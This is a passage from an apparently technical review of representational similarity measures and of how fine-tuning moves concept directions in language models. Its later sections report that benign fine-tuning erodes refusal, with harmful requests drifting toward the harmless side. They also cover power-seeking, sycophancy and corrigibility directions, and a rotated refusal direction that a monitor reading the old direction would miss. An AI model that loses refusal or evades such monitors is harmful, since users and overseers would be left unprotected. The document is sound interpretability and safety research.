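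*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) provides evidence that ordinary training can produce such differences. In the paper's simplest model, four neurons encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle φ gives an equally good code if the task treats all directions alike. But the similarity between two inputs 90 degrees apart is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. On four evenly spaced inputs, CKA between the codes at these two angles is only about 0.82.

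They then trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on 180 rotated copies of one image of a Japanese character. Each network ended up with its own arbitrary offset. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the offset had a correlation of 0.76 with the similarity of two test inputs, but only 0.03 with the reconstruction error. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91. In simulations on simpler data, the offset drifted as training continued on the same task, so a network's similarity table changed from one checkpoint to the next.

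The effect depends on the neurons being few or narrowly tuned. If each neuron's range of response stays fixed, the variation shrinks with the square of the number of neurons, so it may be small in a wide layer. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also don't think the effect is always a flaw, since a researcher may want to know which of several equivalent codes a network uses.

### Tests against behaviour

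These constructions do not show how the scores perform on unedited networks. Ding and colleagues tested this by holding the scores to two requirements. A score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and should not respond to changes that don't (specificity).

To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components (uncorrelated directions of variation in the activations) from BERT's last layer, starting with those that had the least variance. They counted the change as detectable once the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two BERTs with different random starting weights. They also trained a probe to classify sentiment as positive or negative, which was 80% accurate before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing. CKA detected the change only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy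 had fallen to 63%. The Procrustes distance detected it at about 85% deletion, with the probe at 70%, and PWCCA, a weighted form of canonical correlation, detected it at about 55%, with the probe at 75%.

PWCCA did badly on specificity, however. It scored layer 7 of one BERT as further from layer 7 of another BERT than from any other layer in its own network. CKA scored the two seventh layers as more similar to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10.

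Ding and colleagues then checked whether larger distances went with larger differences in performance. For each collection of models, they took the best performer as the reference and computed the rank correlation between the models' distances from it and their differences from it in performance. The correlation would be 1 if the two rankings agreed perfectly.

| What varied among the BERT models | Performance compared | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
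|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training seed and layer | sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Pre-training seed and components deleted | sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | test on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | test on numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

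The third row, the most relevant to fine-tuning, covers 100 copies of one pre-trained BERT, fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. Their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The distances tracked those differences moderately well, even though Ding and colleagues measured them on ordinary sentences. In the last two rows, there is almost no relationship. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little for the scores to detect, or that variation from two sources was harder to account for.

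This test always uses the best model as the reference, so any model that differs in performance is worse. The correlations show how well a score tracks how much worse a model is, but not whether the score could distinguish a worse model from a better one. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey that covers other such tests, reports that no measure consistently did best.

Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, studied fine-tuning more directly with E5, a model that turns texts into vectors for search. Tonmoy trained one version to match queries with relevant passages, which resembles E5's original training, trained another to fill in hidden words in the same passages, and added random noise to the weights of a third. Tonmoy then measured CKA on a fixed set of search queries and the share of each query's ten nearest neighbours that stayed the same. The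 last two columns give the change in search quality, in points out of 100, on a general benchmark (MS MARCO) and a medical one (NFCorpus).

| Change to E5 | CKA | Neighbours kept | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching queries to passages | 0.884 | 60% | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise in the weights | 0.880 | 57% | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Filling in hidden words | 0.807 | 43% | −10.2 | −12.7 |

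Tonmoy presents these changes as matched in size, but they match only roughly, and the model that did worst had also changed most. The first two rows are a cleaner comparison because their CKA scores are almost equal, yet the noisy model lost nearly five times as much on medical search as the other. That ratio is only approximate, since Tonmoy averaged the trained models' results over three random seeds but reports no comparable spread for the noise.

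In BERT, which is poor at search to begin with, the version that changed more performed better, the opposite of the result in E5. Training to match queries with passages kept only 32% of BERT's neighbours and added 15.95 points on NFCorpus. Training to fill in hidden words, which is how BERT originally learned, kept 84% and added 1.17 points. In both models, the larger change came with the larger effect on performance. These results fit Tonmoy's conclusion that similarity scores work as "change detectors" but cannot predict the sign or scale of a change in performance across different kinds of training.

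The scores in this experiment also depended on the inputs. For the version of E5 that filled in hidden words, CKA was 0.807 on search queries and 0.738 on medical passages. The ranking of the versions stayed almost the same on every set of inputs that Tonmoy tried, so the order of a set of scores may be more dependable than their values.

### Can one remove the irrelevant part?

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that similar function implies similar representation. They start from the contravariance principle that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are for a network of a given size to solve it. They prove that, under certain conditions, if two networks without redundant units solve a sufficiently hard task and a linear map connects their final layers, their earlier layers must match too, almost unit by unit.

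They agree that this does not rescue raw RSA or CKA, because two networks can use the same features and still have different numbers of copies of each. Their answer builds on the work of Theiss and colleagues, who split a layer's similarity table into two parts:

similarity table = task-relevant core + task-irrelevant remainder

The core comes from features that the network's function requires, and the remainder comes from features that cancel out or that no later layer uses. The remainder can dominate the raw score. Yamins and Nayebi propose putting both networks into a standard form before comparing them. This removes the remainder and leaves cores that must agree under the conditions Yamins and Nayebi set.

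Theiss and colleagues analyse one such standard form, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that compute a given function with a layer of a given width. Under conditions they specify, the remainder disappears, and each feature's weight in the similarity table depends on how much it contributes to the output. There is some reason to expect training to favour solutions of this type. In linear networks, Braun and colleagues found that solutions with small readout weights and small hidden activations are the most robust to random errors in the weights, and that these solutions have a unique similarity table.

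It is doubtful that large models meet the conditions. Theiss and colleagues object that contravariance need not hold in networks with more neurons than the task requires, and model size has tended to grow along with task difficulty. Yamins and Nayebi themselves list the absence of redundancy as an assumption to check in future work. Their unit-by-unit result also fails for a transformer's residual stream, where researchers often measure the effects of fine-tuning, although the weaker linear match still holds.

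A perfect version of the core would stop duplicated or unused features from lowering the score. But comparing two cores would still give one symmetric number, so we could not tell from it which model had the stronger task feature.

Another defence of strict scores is that they tell models apart well. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 image models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each score, it calculated d′, the difference between average similarity within families and average similarity between them, divided by the typical spread. RSA separated the families best, with a d′ of 3.95. Soft matching, which pairs up individual units, reached 3.59, Procrustes reached 3.03, and a measure that allows any linear map between models reached only 2.02.

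So the restrictions built into RSA retain useful information about how a network was built and trained. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a good score should group models by family, and that models from different families may have converged. Recognising a family is also easier than describing what changed within one model, because it requires only consistent differences between families.

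### What a high or low score does support

A CKA score very close to 1 is evidence that, at this layer and on these inputs, the main directions of variation kept their arrangement, apart from any rotation, shift or uniform rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi prove that near-perfect linear CKA guarantees a close fit between the two sets of activations after a rotation and a change of scale. Such a score can help identify where a model came from. *AttnDiff* applies CKA to features of a model's attention and reports 0.9992 between Llama-2-7B and a merged model derived from it, while unrelated families score low. However, a high score is not enough to establish that a fine-tuned model is unchanged, because the behaviour that matters may occur on a rare type of prompt or depend on a low-variance direction.

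A score clearly below the level that repeated runs or different random seeds produce shows that the arrangement of these inputs has changed, but not that the model has lost an ability or even that its outputs differ. One outlier can account for much of the drop, so it is worth recomputing the score without the inputs whose activations moved furthest.

Similarity scores are most useful when the comparisons use the same base model, inputs and formula. A larger drop at one layer than at another, or after one kind of training than after another, is then reasonable evidence of where to look more closely.

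## In which layers does the change lie?

To locate a change, researchers compute a change score between the base model and the fine-tuned model at each layer and plot the scores against depth to get a depth profile. A straight line fitted to the profile has a positive slope if the change tends to grow towards the output and a negative slope if it tends to shrink.

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, calls this slope the locality gradient and measured it across 240 fine-tuning runs. Every comparison used the same 290 inputs about mathematics and relations. Billa recorded activations at seven relative depths, where 0.10 is a tenth of the way through the layers and 1.00 is the last layer, and averaged them over each input's tokens. The two change scores were 1 − CKA and the unsquared Procrustes distance, which reaches about 1.41 for unrelated representations.

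For example, Billa gave BERT-base more training on its original task of filling in hidden words, with these results:

| Relative depth | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.243 | 0.330 |

The best-fitting line through the seven points is

distance = 0.265 × depth + 0.021

so the locality gradient is 0.265.

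### A rise towards the output

Billa's 15 models ranged from about 110 million to 6.9 billion weights. Most were transformers, but they also included Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network, which both process text in sequence without standard attention. Billa trained them on Wikipedia sentences with two kinds of objectives. Some resembled the models' original training, such as predicting the next word or a hidden span of words. Others, such as SimCSE and Barlow Twins, trained a model to give matching vectors to two versions of the same sentence.

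The main experiment paired nine of the models with four or five objectives each and trained every pair in five standard ways, giving 190 runs. By both scores, change increased towards the output in 189 of them. The exception, a run of the code model CodeGen, had a slope of −0.03. Of the other 50 runs, 20 used a special control, 16 were repeats with new random seeds and 14 used larger models.

Two of the five training methods favoured this result. One gave lower layers smaller learning rates, and the other froze the bottom half of the network. But the slopes were also positive when every layer had the same learning rate, so these choices can't explain the whole pattern.

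The slope can be positive even when the middle layers changed more than the last one. When Billa trained Pythia-160m on SimCSE, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 near the input, 1.18 at a depth of 0.40 and 0.57 at the last layer. The slope was positive because the distance near the input was so low, and at 0.418 it was well above BERT's 0.265.

The slopes varied little with model size. For next-word prediction, OPT, a family of language models from Meta, had a slope of 0.208 at 125 million weights and 0.197 at 6.7 billion. Pythia had slopes of 0.131 at 160 million and 0.147 at 6.9 billion. Billa used LoRA for the largest models and full fine-tuning for the smallest, so the models compared here differ in fine-tuning method as well as size.

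Billa did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, but other studies have found changes in late layers after both. Zhao and colleagues found that CKA dropped near the output after instruction tuning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked features from sparse autoencoders through 13 checkpoints of a reinforcement learning run. The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27.

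These profiles can be very repeatable. In a worked example in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), CKA fell most at the third-to-last layer, and the profile correlated at 0.99 with profiles from paraphrased prompts and from fine-tuning runs with other seeds. The paper still labels the evidence correlational, because a stable profile does not show that the layer produces the new behaviour.

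The models differed more in how sharply the change was concentrated. Averaged over objectives, the last of the seven points accounted for 41% of the total change measured by CKA in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m, 98% in GPT-2 medium and 100% in OPT-125m. Billa concludes that architecture determines this concentration more than the objective does. However, CKA exaggerates the concentration because it is insensitive to small changes. Summing Procrustes distances instead gives the last point a 56% share in OPT-125m's ordinary run on next-word prediction.

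### The equal-step control

Change may grow towards the output simply because training alters the later layers' weights more. The loss is computed at the output, and the training signal passes backwards from there, often weakening on the way. Billa's equal-step control removes this difference in three steps:

1. Let the training algorithm make its usual update, ΔW, to each layer's weights, W.
2. Measure the length of the update and the length of the weights before it.
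3. Rescale the update to one thousandth of the weights' length, keeping its direction.

As a formula, this is

new W = old W + 0.001 × (‖W‖ / ‖ΔW‖) × ΔW

Suppose two layers both have weights of length 50, and the algorithm proposes an update of length 0.2 for the later layer and 0.01 for the earlier one. The control shrinks the first update and enlarges the second so that both have length 0.05. The slope should then disappear if larger updates near the output were its only cause. If it remains, the directions of the updates or the way the network carries changes forward must contribute.

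Billa applied the control to five small transformers and later to two larger ones. The models differ in layer design. In a sequential block, the MLP receives the attention output, while in a parallel block, attention and the MLP take the same input and the model adds their outputs. The table gives some of the Procrustes slopes.

| Model | Block | Objective | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
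| BERT-base | sequential | hidden words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| BERT-base | sequential | SimCSE | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | next word | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | next word | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | next word | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | next word | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | next word | 0.219 | 0.099 |
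| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | next word | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The small sequential models kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 cases, and both exceptions were SimCSE runs. The small parallel models kept a clearly positive slope in only 2 of 8 cases, both in CodeGen. So unequal updates account for the slope in only some of the models.

That contrast between designs did not hold at larger sizes. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion weights, both designs had positive slopes for next-word prediction, and the parallel model's slope was steeper. With only one model of each design at that size, it is hard to tell whether block design ever had a consistent effect. The small models also differed in training data and tokenizers, as Billa acknowledges.

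Pythia-160m had a slope of zero, although the amount of change varied widely across the network. Under the control, its seven distances were 0.37, 0.81, 0.96, 0.88, 0.77, 0.70 and 0.48. The change was greatest in the middle of the network and smaller towards both ends, so a straight line fitted to these distances is flat.

The control also altered the models much more than standard training did. Billa chose the value of 0.001 to keep the total change comparable, but BERT's distances on the hidden-word task rose from 0.07–0.33 to 0.29–0.51. GPT-2's distances on SimCSE were all between 0.97 and 1.13, not far below the 1.41 expected for unrelated representations. The slope vanished in that run because training had disrupted every layer. According to Billa, SimCSE sends almost no training signal to the early layers of such models, so enlarging their updates mostly enlarges noise. The SimCSE and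 Barlow Twins runs are therefore weak evidence about where a model would normally change, and the next-word runs are more informative.

A slope that remains after the control doesn't necessarily mean that the later layers did more of the learning. Changes persist in the residual stream, so later layers would show a change even if fine-tuning had altered only layer 1. If every layer added an independent disturbance of length 1, the total would typically have a length of about 1.7 after three layers and 3.5 after twelve. Activations also tend to get longer with depth, so the score might rise less than this or not at all. Repeating the experiment with equally long updates in random directions would show how much of the slope could come from accumulation alone.

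### Comparing scores across layers

Goerttler and Obermayer (2024), in *Unveiling the Dynamics of Transfer Learning Representations*, argue that researchers should not judge which layers matter by comparing how similar each layer remains to its starting state. Later layers also change more when a network is trained from random weights, so a peak in change at the later layers after fine-tuning may not be specific to fine-tuning.

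The same score can also mean different things at different depths. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that similar inputs tend to have similar activations in the first few layers, whatever the network has learned. Two networks with random weights can therefore get a high CKA score there. The inputs may contribute more to a score of 0.98 at layer 2 than to the same score at layer 20.

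The equal-step control addresses only part of this objection, because it equalises the size of the weight updates but does not remove the influence of the inputs or the accumulation of changes. Still, if measurement alone made later layers appear more changed, every equal-step run should have a positive slope, and Pythia-160m's next-word run does not. The scoring method therefore does not automatically produce the rise in BERT and GPT-2, though it could still contribute to it.

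Goerttler and Obermayer recommend comparing a network's change on one problem with its change on similar problems, which they create by gradually randomising a dataset's labels. The right comparison depends on the network's starting point. In their 2022 experiments, random labels changed a pre-trained network more than real labels did, but changed a network with random starting weights less than real labels did, especially in its early layers.

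Billa's tables allow a simpler comparison of this kind. BERT has little new to learn from its original objective, so its change on that objective can serve as a baseline at each depth. Each ratio below is the Procrustes distance for one of the other objectives divided by that baseline.

| Relative depth | Hidden words (baseline) | SimCSE | Ratio | Barlow Twins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.099 | 1.5 | 0.092 | 1.4 |
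| 0.25 | 0.098 | 0.183 | 1.9 | 0.172 | 1.8 |
| 0.40 | 0.113 | 0.210 | 1.9 | 0.224 | 2.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.151 | 0.289 | 1.9 | 0.376 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.205 | 0.379 | 1.8 | 0.489 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.243 | 0.471 | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 |
| 1.00 | 0.330 | 0.657 | 2.0 | 0.691 | 2.1 |

All three raw profiles rise towards the output, but the ratios to the baseline mostly do not. SimCSE changed BERT almost twice as much as the baseline did at every depth from 0.25 onwards. With Barlow Twins, the ratio was highest just past the middle of the network. These are single runs of one small model, so the exact position of that peak may not be reliable. But they show that raw scores can peak near the output even when the task effect is spread across the network.

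Before any training, Billa also measured how much each objective's training signal at the last layer differed from that of the model's original objective. In eight of the nine main models, objectives that differed more tended to produce steeper slopes. Doubling the change at every layer also doubles the slope, so this finding may mean mainly that objectives less like the original change a model more, although Billa treats steepness as part of the profile's shape.

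### Output format in robot models

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares the same layer after different kinds of fine-tuning, which avoids comparisons between layers. It examines vision-language-action models, which produce a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. One model, OpenVLA, outputs movements as discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words, while a version called OFT outputs continuous numbers.

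Grant and colleagues fed both versions the same images from four sets of simulated tasks. At each layer they averaged the activations over 50 images per set and computed the cosine between the two versions' averages. They then compared four OFT models, each fine-tuned on a different set of tasks.

| Layer | OpenVLA and OFT | OFT models trained on different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | above 0.999 | – |
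| 16 | about 0.997 | 0.998 to 0.999 |
| 31 (last) | 0.917 to 0.938 | 0.973 to 0.992 |

The averages at the last layer were 20 to 24 degrees apart when the output format differed and 7 to 13 degrees apart when only the training tasks differed. Grant and colleagues conclude that the output format reshapes the late layers more than the choice of tasks does.

Goerttler and Obermayer's objection does not apply because both comparisons concern layer 31. But the two versions of the model differ in more than output format, since OFT also lets tokens attend to later positions. The four sets of tasks all come from the same simulator. The cosine of two averages would also miss a change that moved some inputs in one direction and others in the opposite direction. The result suggests only that a large change near the output may reflect the form of the answer as much as the skill behind it.

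### Is the task learned in the later layers?

Change can peak in the late layers even when a model has learned very little. Developers have nonetheless taken the late peak as a reason to freeze lower layers or place adapters near the output, believing that the model learns the task there. BERT's steepest slope, averaging 1.09, came from training it to judge whether one sentence follows another. Before this training, its output layer predicted "yes" for 88% of the inputs, although only half were true pairs, and its loss was 3.2. In shorter runs with adapters, Billa reports a final loss of about 0.69, the same as always giving both answers equal probability. Much of the change near the output may have corrected BERT's initial overconfidence without teaching it to recognise the right pairs.

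Mamba barely improved when Billa trained it to predict hidden spans, because it couldn't use the text after the gap. Even so, its slope was 0.41, about the same as the 0.40 for next-word prediction.

Experiments that train only some layers also suggest that the layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues found that weight updates in OLMo2-13B were about twice as large in the last layer as in the early ones. They then fine-tuned OLMo2 models with adapters in only some layers, keeping the number of trainable weights roughly constant. On grade-school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-weight model scored 37.5% with adapters in one intermediate fifth of its layers, compared with 28% with adapters throughout. The 1-billion-weight model scored 13.5% with adapters only in the top fifth, compared with 19% with adapters throughout.

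The best group of middle layers varied between models, and picking it after seeing the results probably overstates its advantage. There is better evidence that training the top layers works less well. Zhao and colleagues divided the layers of OLMo2-13B into tenths. On a dataset about toxic language, the model's accuracy was 47.7% after they trained the fifth tenth and 38.2% after they trained the last.

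*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) found a similar mismatch across many fine-tuned models. Weights changed most in the upper layers, but changes in the middle layers correlated most strongly with performance gains. In Billa's experiments, which layers needed training depended on the objective. Training only the top two layers of Mamba was enough for next-word prediction, but SimCSE required training every layer in both Mamba and BERT, even though its change also peaked in the later layers in most standard runs of those models.

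The original model may partly determine, before any fine-tuning, which layers will be important. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a layer critical if restoring its original weights raises the fine-tuned model's loss. The paper compares a model's layer rankings on this test after fine-tuning on different datasets, and describes the critical layers as largely independent of the data.

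The paper also used CKA to compare neighbouring layers of the model before fine-tuning and find where the representation changes abruptly. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a 32-layer language model from Meta, the largest shifts came between layers 8 and 14 on every test set, with little change after layer 15. Other models had different patterns, which suggests that the position of these shifts is a property of the original model.

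These layers come well before the late peak in the usual depth profiles. If their position depends mainly on the original model, finding them again after fine-tuning is not evidence of a task-specific change. To show such a change, researchers would need to find a difference between tasks at the same layer, and then test whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

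## Which way did a known concept move?

Researchers can measure how fine-tuning moved a known concept, such as refusal, at a given layer. They take examples that show the concept and examples that don't, find the direction that separates the two groups in the base model, and run the same examples through the fine-tuned model. Unlike RSA and CKA, this method uses labels that mark which examples show the concept.

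### Estimating a direction

For refusal, the two groups are usually harmful requests, which the base model tends to refuse, and harmless ones. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, they are sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to the same questions. Researchers record the model's activations on every example at one layer and token position, and average them within each group. The concept direction is the difference between the two averages:

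w = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average for examples that show the concept and μ₋ is the average for the others. The length ‖w‖ is the distance between the averages.

Anything else that differs between the groups also ends up in *w*. If the harmful requests are longer than the harmless ones, *w* partly measures request length. Sampling error also adds to *w*. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, the averages of two groups of 50 examples would be about 13 apart even if the concept made no difference. The same error in both models pulls the ratio of the lengths of their *w* vectors towards 1, so too few examples can hide a real change.

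### Choosing a layer

For each model and concept, Elcock and colleagues chose the layer where a straight boundary best separated held-out examples of the concept from held-out counterexamples. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a random example scores higher than a random counterexample. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Held-out examples matter because a layer can show the largest gap partly by luck. If researchers measured the gap on the same examples they used to choose the layer, the base model's value would be too high, and fine-tuning would seem to shrink it even if nothing had changed. Choosing a different layer for each concept also makes concepts harder to compare, because their results may come from different depths, where fine-tuning changes activations by different amounts.

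A model does not necessarily use a concept at a layer where the concept is easy to read. In their 2024 study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues computed a direction at every layer and token position and kept the one that most changed the model's behaviour when they intervened on it, as *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) similarly looked for a layer where steering had a strong effect but left the output coherent.

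### Three numbers

Computing the direction again in the fine-tuned model gives a second vector, *w′*. Three measurements then describe the change:

- The separation ratio, ‖w′‖ / ‖w‖, is the new distance between the group averages divided by the old one.
- The angle between *w* and *w′* shows how far the direction has turned.
- The signed projection of the activation difference onto *w* shows how far the inputs moved along the old direction. Researchers can average it over all inputs or over each group separately.

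In the four-point example, the positive inputs average (1, 0) in the base model and the negative ones (−1, 0), so *w* is (2, 0). The four imaginary rounds of fine-tuning give these values:

| Change to the layer | Separation ratio | Angle | Projection, positive inputs | Projection, negative inputs | Projection, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task coordinate doubled | 2 | 0° | +1 | −1 | 0 |
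| Task coordinate halved | 0.5 | 0° | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Every point shifted by (3, 0) | 1 | 0° | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Every point rotated 90 degrees | 1 | 90° | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The separation ratio distinguishes doubling from halving, which neither RSA nor CKA could do, but it does not detect the shift or the rotation. The angle detects only the rotation, and the projection averaged over all inputs detects only the shift. Separate projections for the two groups differ in all four rows. But they cannot distinguish a rotated concept from an erased one, because setting the task coordinate to zero for every input would also give −1 and +1, though the separation ratio would be 0 in that case.

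The ratio and the angle together determine how much of the gap remains along the old direction:

new gap along w / old gap along w = separation ratio × cosine of the angle

After the rotation, this is 1 × 0 = 0. A monitor that reads only the old direction would show no difference between the groups, although they are as far apart as before.

### Seven concepts after training on mathematics and code

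Elcock and colleagues used the separation ratio to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in two Qwen and two Llama models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The training data consisted of competition mathematics and programming problems, and none of it targeted the models' values or safety.

They then tested each model on 15 aspects of its behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and bias. On average across models and tests, supervised fine-tuning changed scores by 4.96 percentage points up or down, and reinforcement learning changed them by 1.53. Supervised fine-tuning improved scores about as often as it worsened them, with changes ranging from −26 to +18 points.

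The team also measured a concept direction at the last input token for each of seven of these behaviours. Supervised fine-tuning shortened several directions, including those for refusal and power-seeking, while those for stereotyping and coordination with other AI systems stayed comparatively stable. Reinforcement learning largely preserved all seven.

Adding the KL penalty, which penalises departures from the base model's output probabilities, put supervised fine-tuning between the two. In tests on two of the models, raising the penalty's strength from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 cut the average change in behaviour from 4.68 points to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29. The refusal direction also recovered. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, its separation ratio was 0.87 at a strength of 0.05 and 0.92 at higher strengths. The penalty opposes good and bad changes alike, so it also reduced some beneficial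 ones.

The experiment shows that these two training recipes disturb the directions by different amounts, but it does not show that reinforcement learning is the reason. The supervised runs used learning rates two to four times as high and took more than twice as many steps, and the reinforcement learning runs included a small KL penalty. Each combination of model, method and dataset was also run only once.

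### How closely did the ratios follow behaviour?

Elcock and colleagues correlated the change in each concept's separation ratio with the signed change in the matching behaviour score.

| Concept | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
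| Stereotyping | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

All seven remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The two negative values are harder to explain. The paper suggests that a direction may represent the absence of a behaviour, or that the behaviour score may run the opposite way. The first suggestion cannot be right for this measurement, because swapping the two groups reverses the direction but leaves its length unchanged. A smaller gap may instead make the model less decisive. The tests for both concepts offer two answers, so a model that distinguishes the answers less well should choose each closer to half the time. That would raise some scores and lower others, depending on where the model started.

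The intervals are probably too narrow because the points are not independent. Their widths imply about 20 trained checkpoints per concept, all descended from the same four models. Reinforcement learning also changed both the directions and the behaviour very little, so those runs are close to zero on both axes. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between the two training recipes rather than a relationship within either. The correlations also do not show that a shorter direction causes the change in behaviour, since training could alter both separately.

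### When the direction turns

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured rotation as well as length. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on three tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples, most of them harmful requests paired with refusals. One version of this safety training taught the model to reproduce the supplied answers. Another, called distillation, trained it only to match the base model's output scores on the same examples.

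The table gives averages over three task orders. The fourth column multiplies the average ratio by the average cosine, so it is approximate.

| Training | Angle from base direction | Separation ratio | Gap left along base direction | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 1 | 1 | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 43° | 0.72 | 0.53 | 69.6% | 3.9% |
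| Tasks and supplied safe answers | 44° | 0.84 | 0.61 | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Tasks and distillation | 13° | 1.01 | 0.99 | 46.7% | 18.1% |

The refusal direction turned almost equally far in the second and third rows and shortened in both, but one model answered more harmful requests than before and the other answered almost none. In Llama-3-8B too, the model that learned the supplied answers refused far more often than the one trained on tasks alone, although its direction had turned further. A preserved direction did not indicate safety either. Distillation left the direction almost unchanged, and the distilled model still answered about half of the harmful requests, as the base model had.

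A common shift could explain the opposite results on Mistral. If the supplied answers moved every request towards refusal, the model would refuse more of both the harmful and the harmless requests, as it did, but the ratio and the angle would not reflect the movement. Signed projections for each group would test this explanation.

It is unclear how much fine-tuning generally rotates a concept's direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared three training objectives in three models and found that each produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those produced by the other two objectives. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that the direction stayed closely aligned from supervised fine-tuning through the later training stages in the published checkpoints of OLMo, an open model.

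### Which group of inputs moved

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the two groups separately in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary instructions, code, mathematics problems and medical questions, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

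For each original model, the team trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They did this at two positions, the last token of the request and the last of the marker tokens that follow it, just before the model begins its answer. They measured separation as the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the spread within the groups, and expressed it as a share of the original model's value.

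| Position | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before, even in models that answered most harmful requests. Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests had stayed where they were. A separation ratio would have shown only that the groups were closer together.

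In the original Llama-3.1-8B, a request asking how to rob a bank scored 1.02 on a scale where the model's harmless average is 0 and its harmful average is 1. After training on general instructions, the request scored 0.52 and the model answered it. After training on mathematics problems, it scored 1.01 and the model refused. Across all 138 models, those that kept less separation between harmful and harmless requests tended to show a larger rise in harmful answers (rank correlation −0.87). Within the models, the harmful requests that got an answer had also moved further toward the harmless average than those still refused, with median scores of 0.39 and 0.62 respectively.

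That is stronger evidence than a correlation across a few models, because the relationship also holds across individual requests, but Cao and colleagues do not treat it as causal. To check how much of the change was specific to harm, they also used a probe for whether a request was long or short. Just before the answer, the separation between long and short requests fell to 0.72 where refusal was kept and 0.58 where it weakened. Fine-tuning therefore changes the representations at this position in general, but the separation by harmfulness followed the change in refusal much more closely than the separation by length did.

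In the models with weakened refusal, training new probes on each fine-tuned model raised the separation just before the answer from 0.38 to 0.67. So part of the loss occurred because the information had moved, as it would under a rotation, and part remained even with the new probes. AUC barely reflected either part, staying at 0.981 or higher, because nearly all the harmful requests still ranked above the harmless ones, though by a smaller margin.

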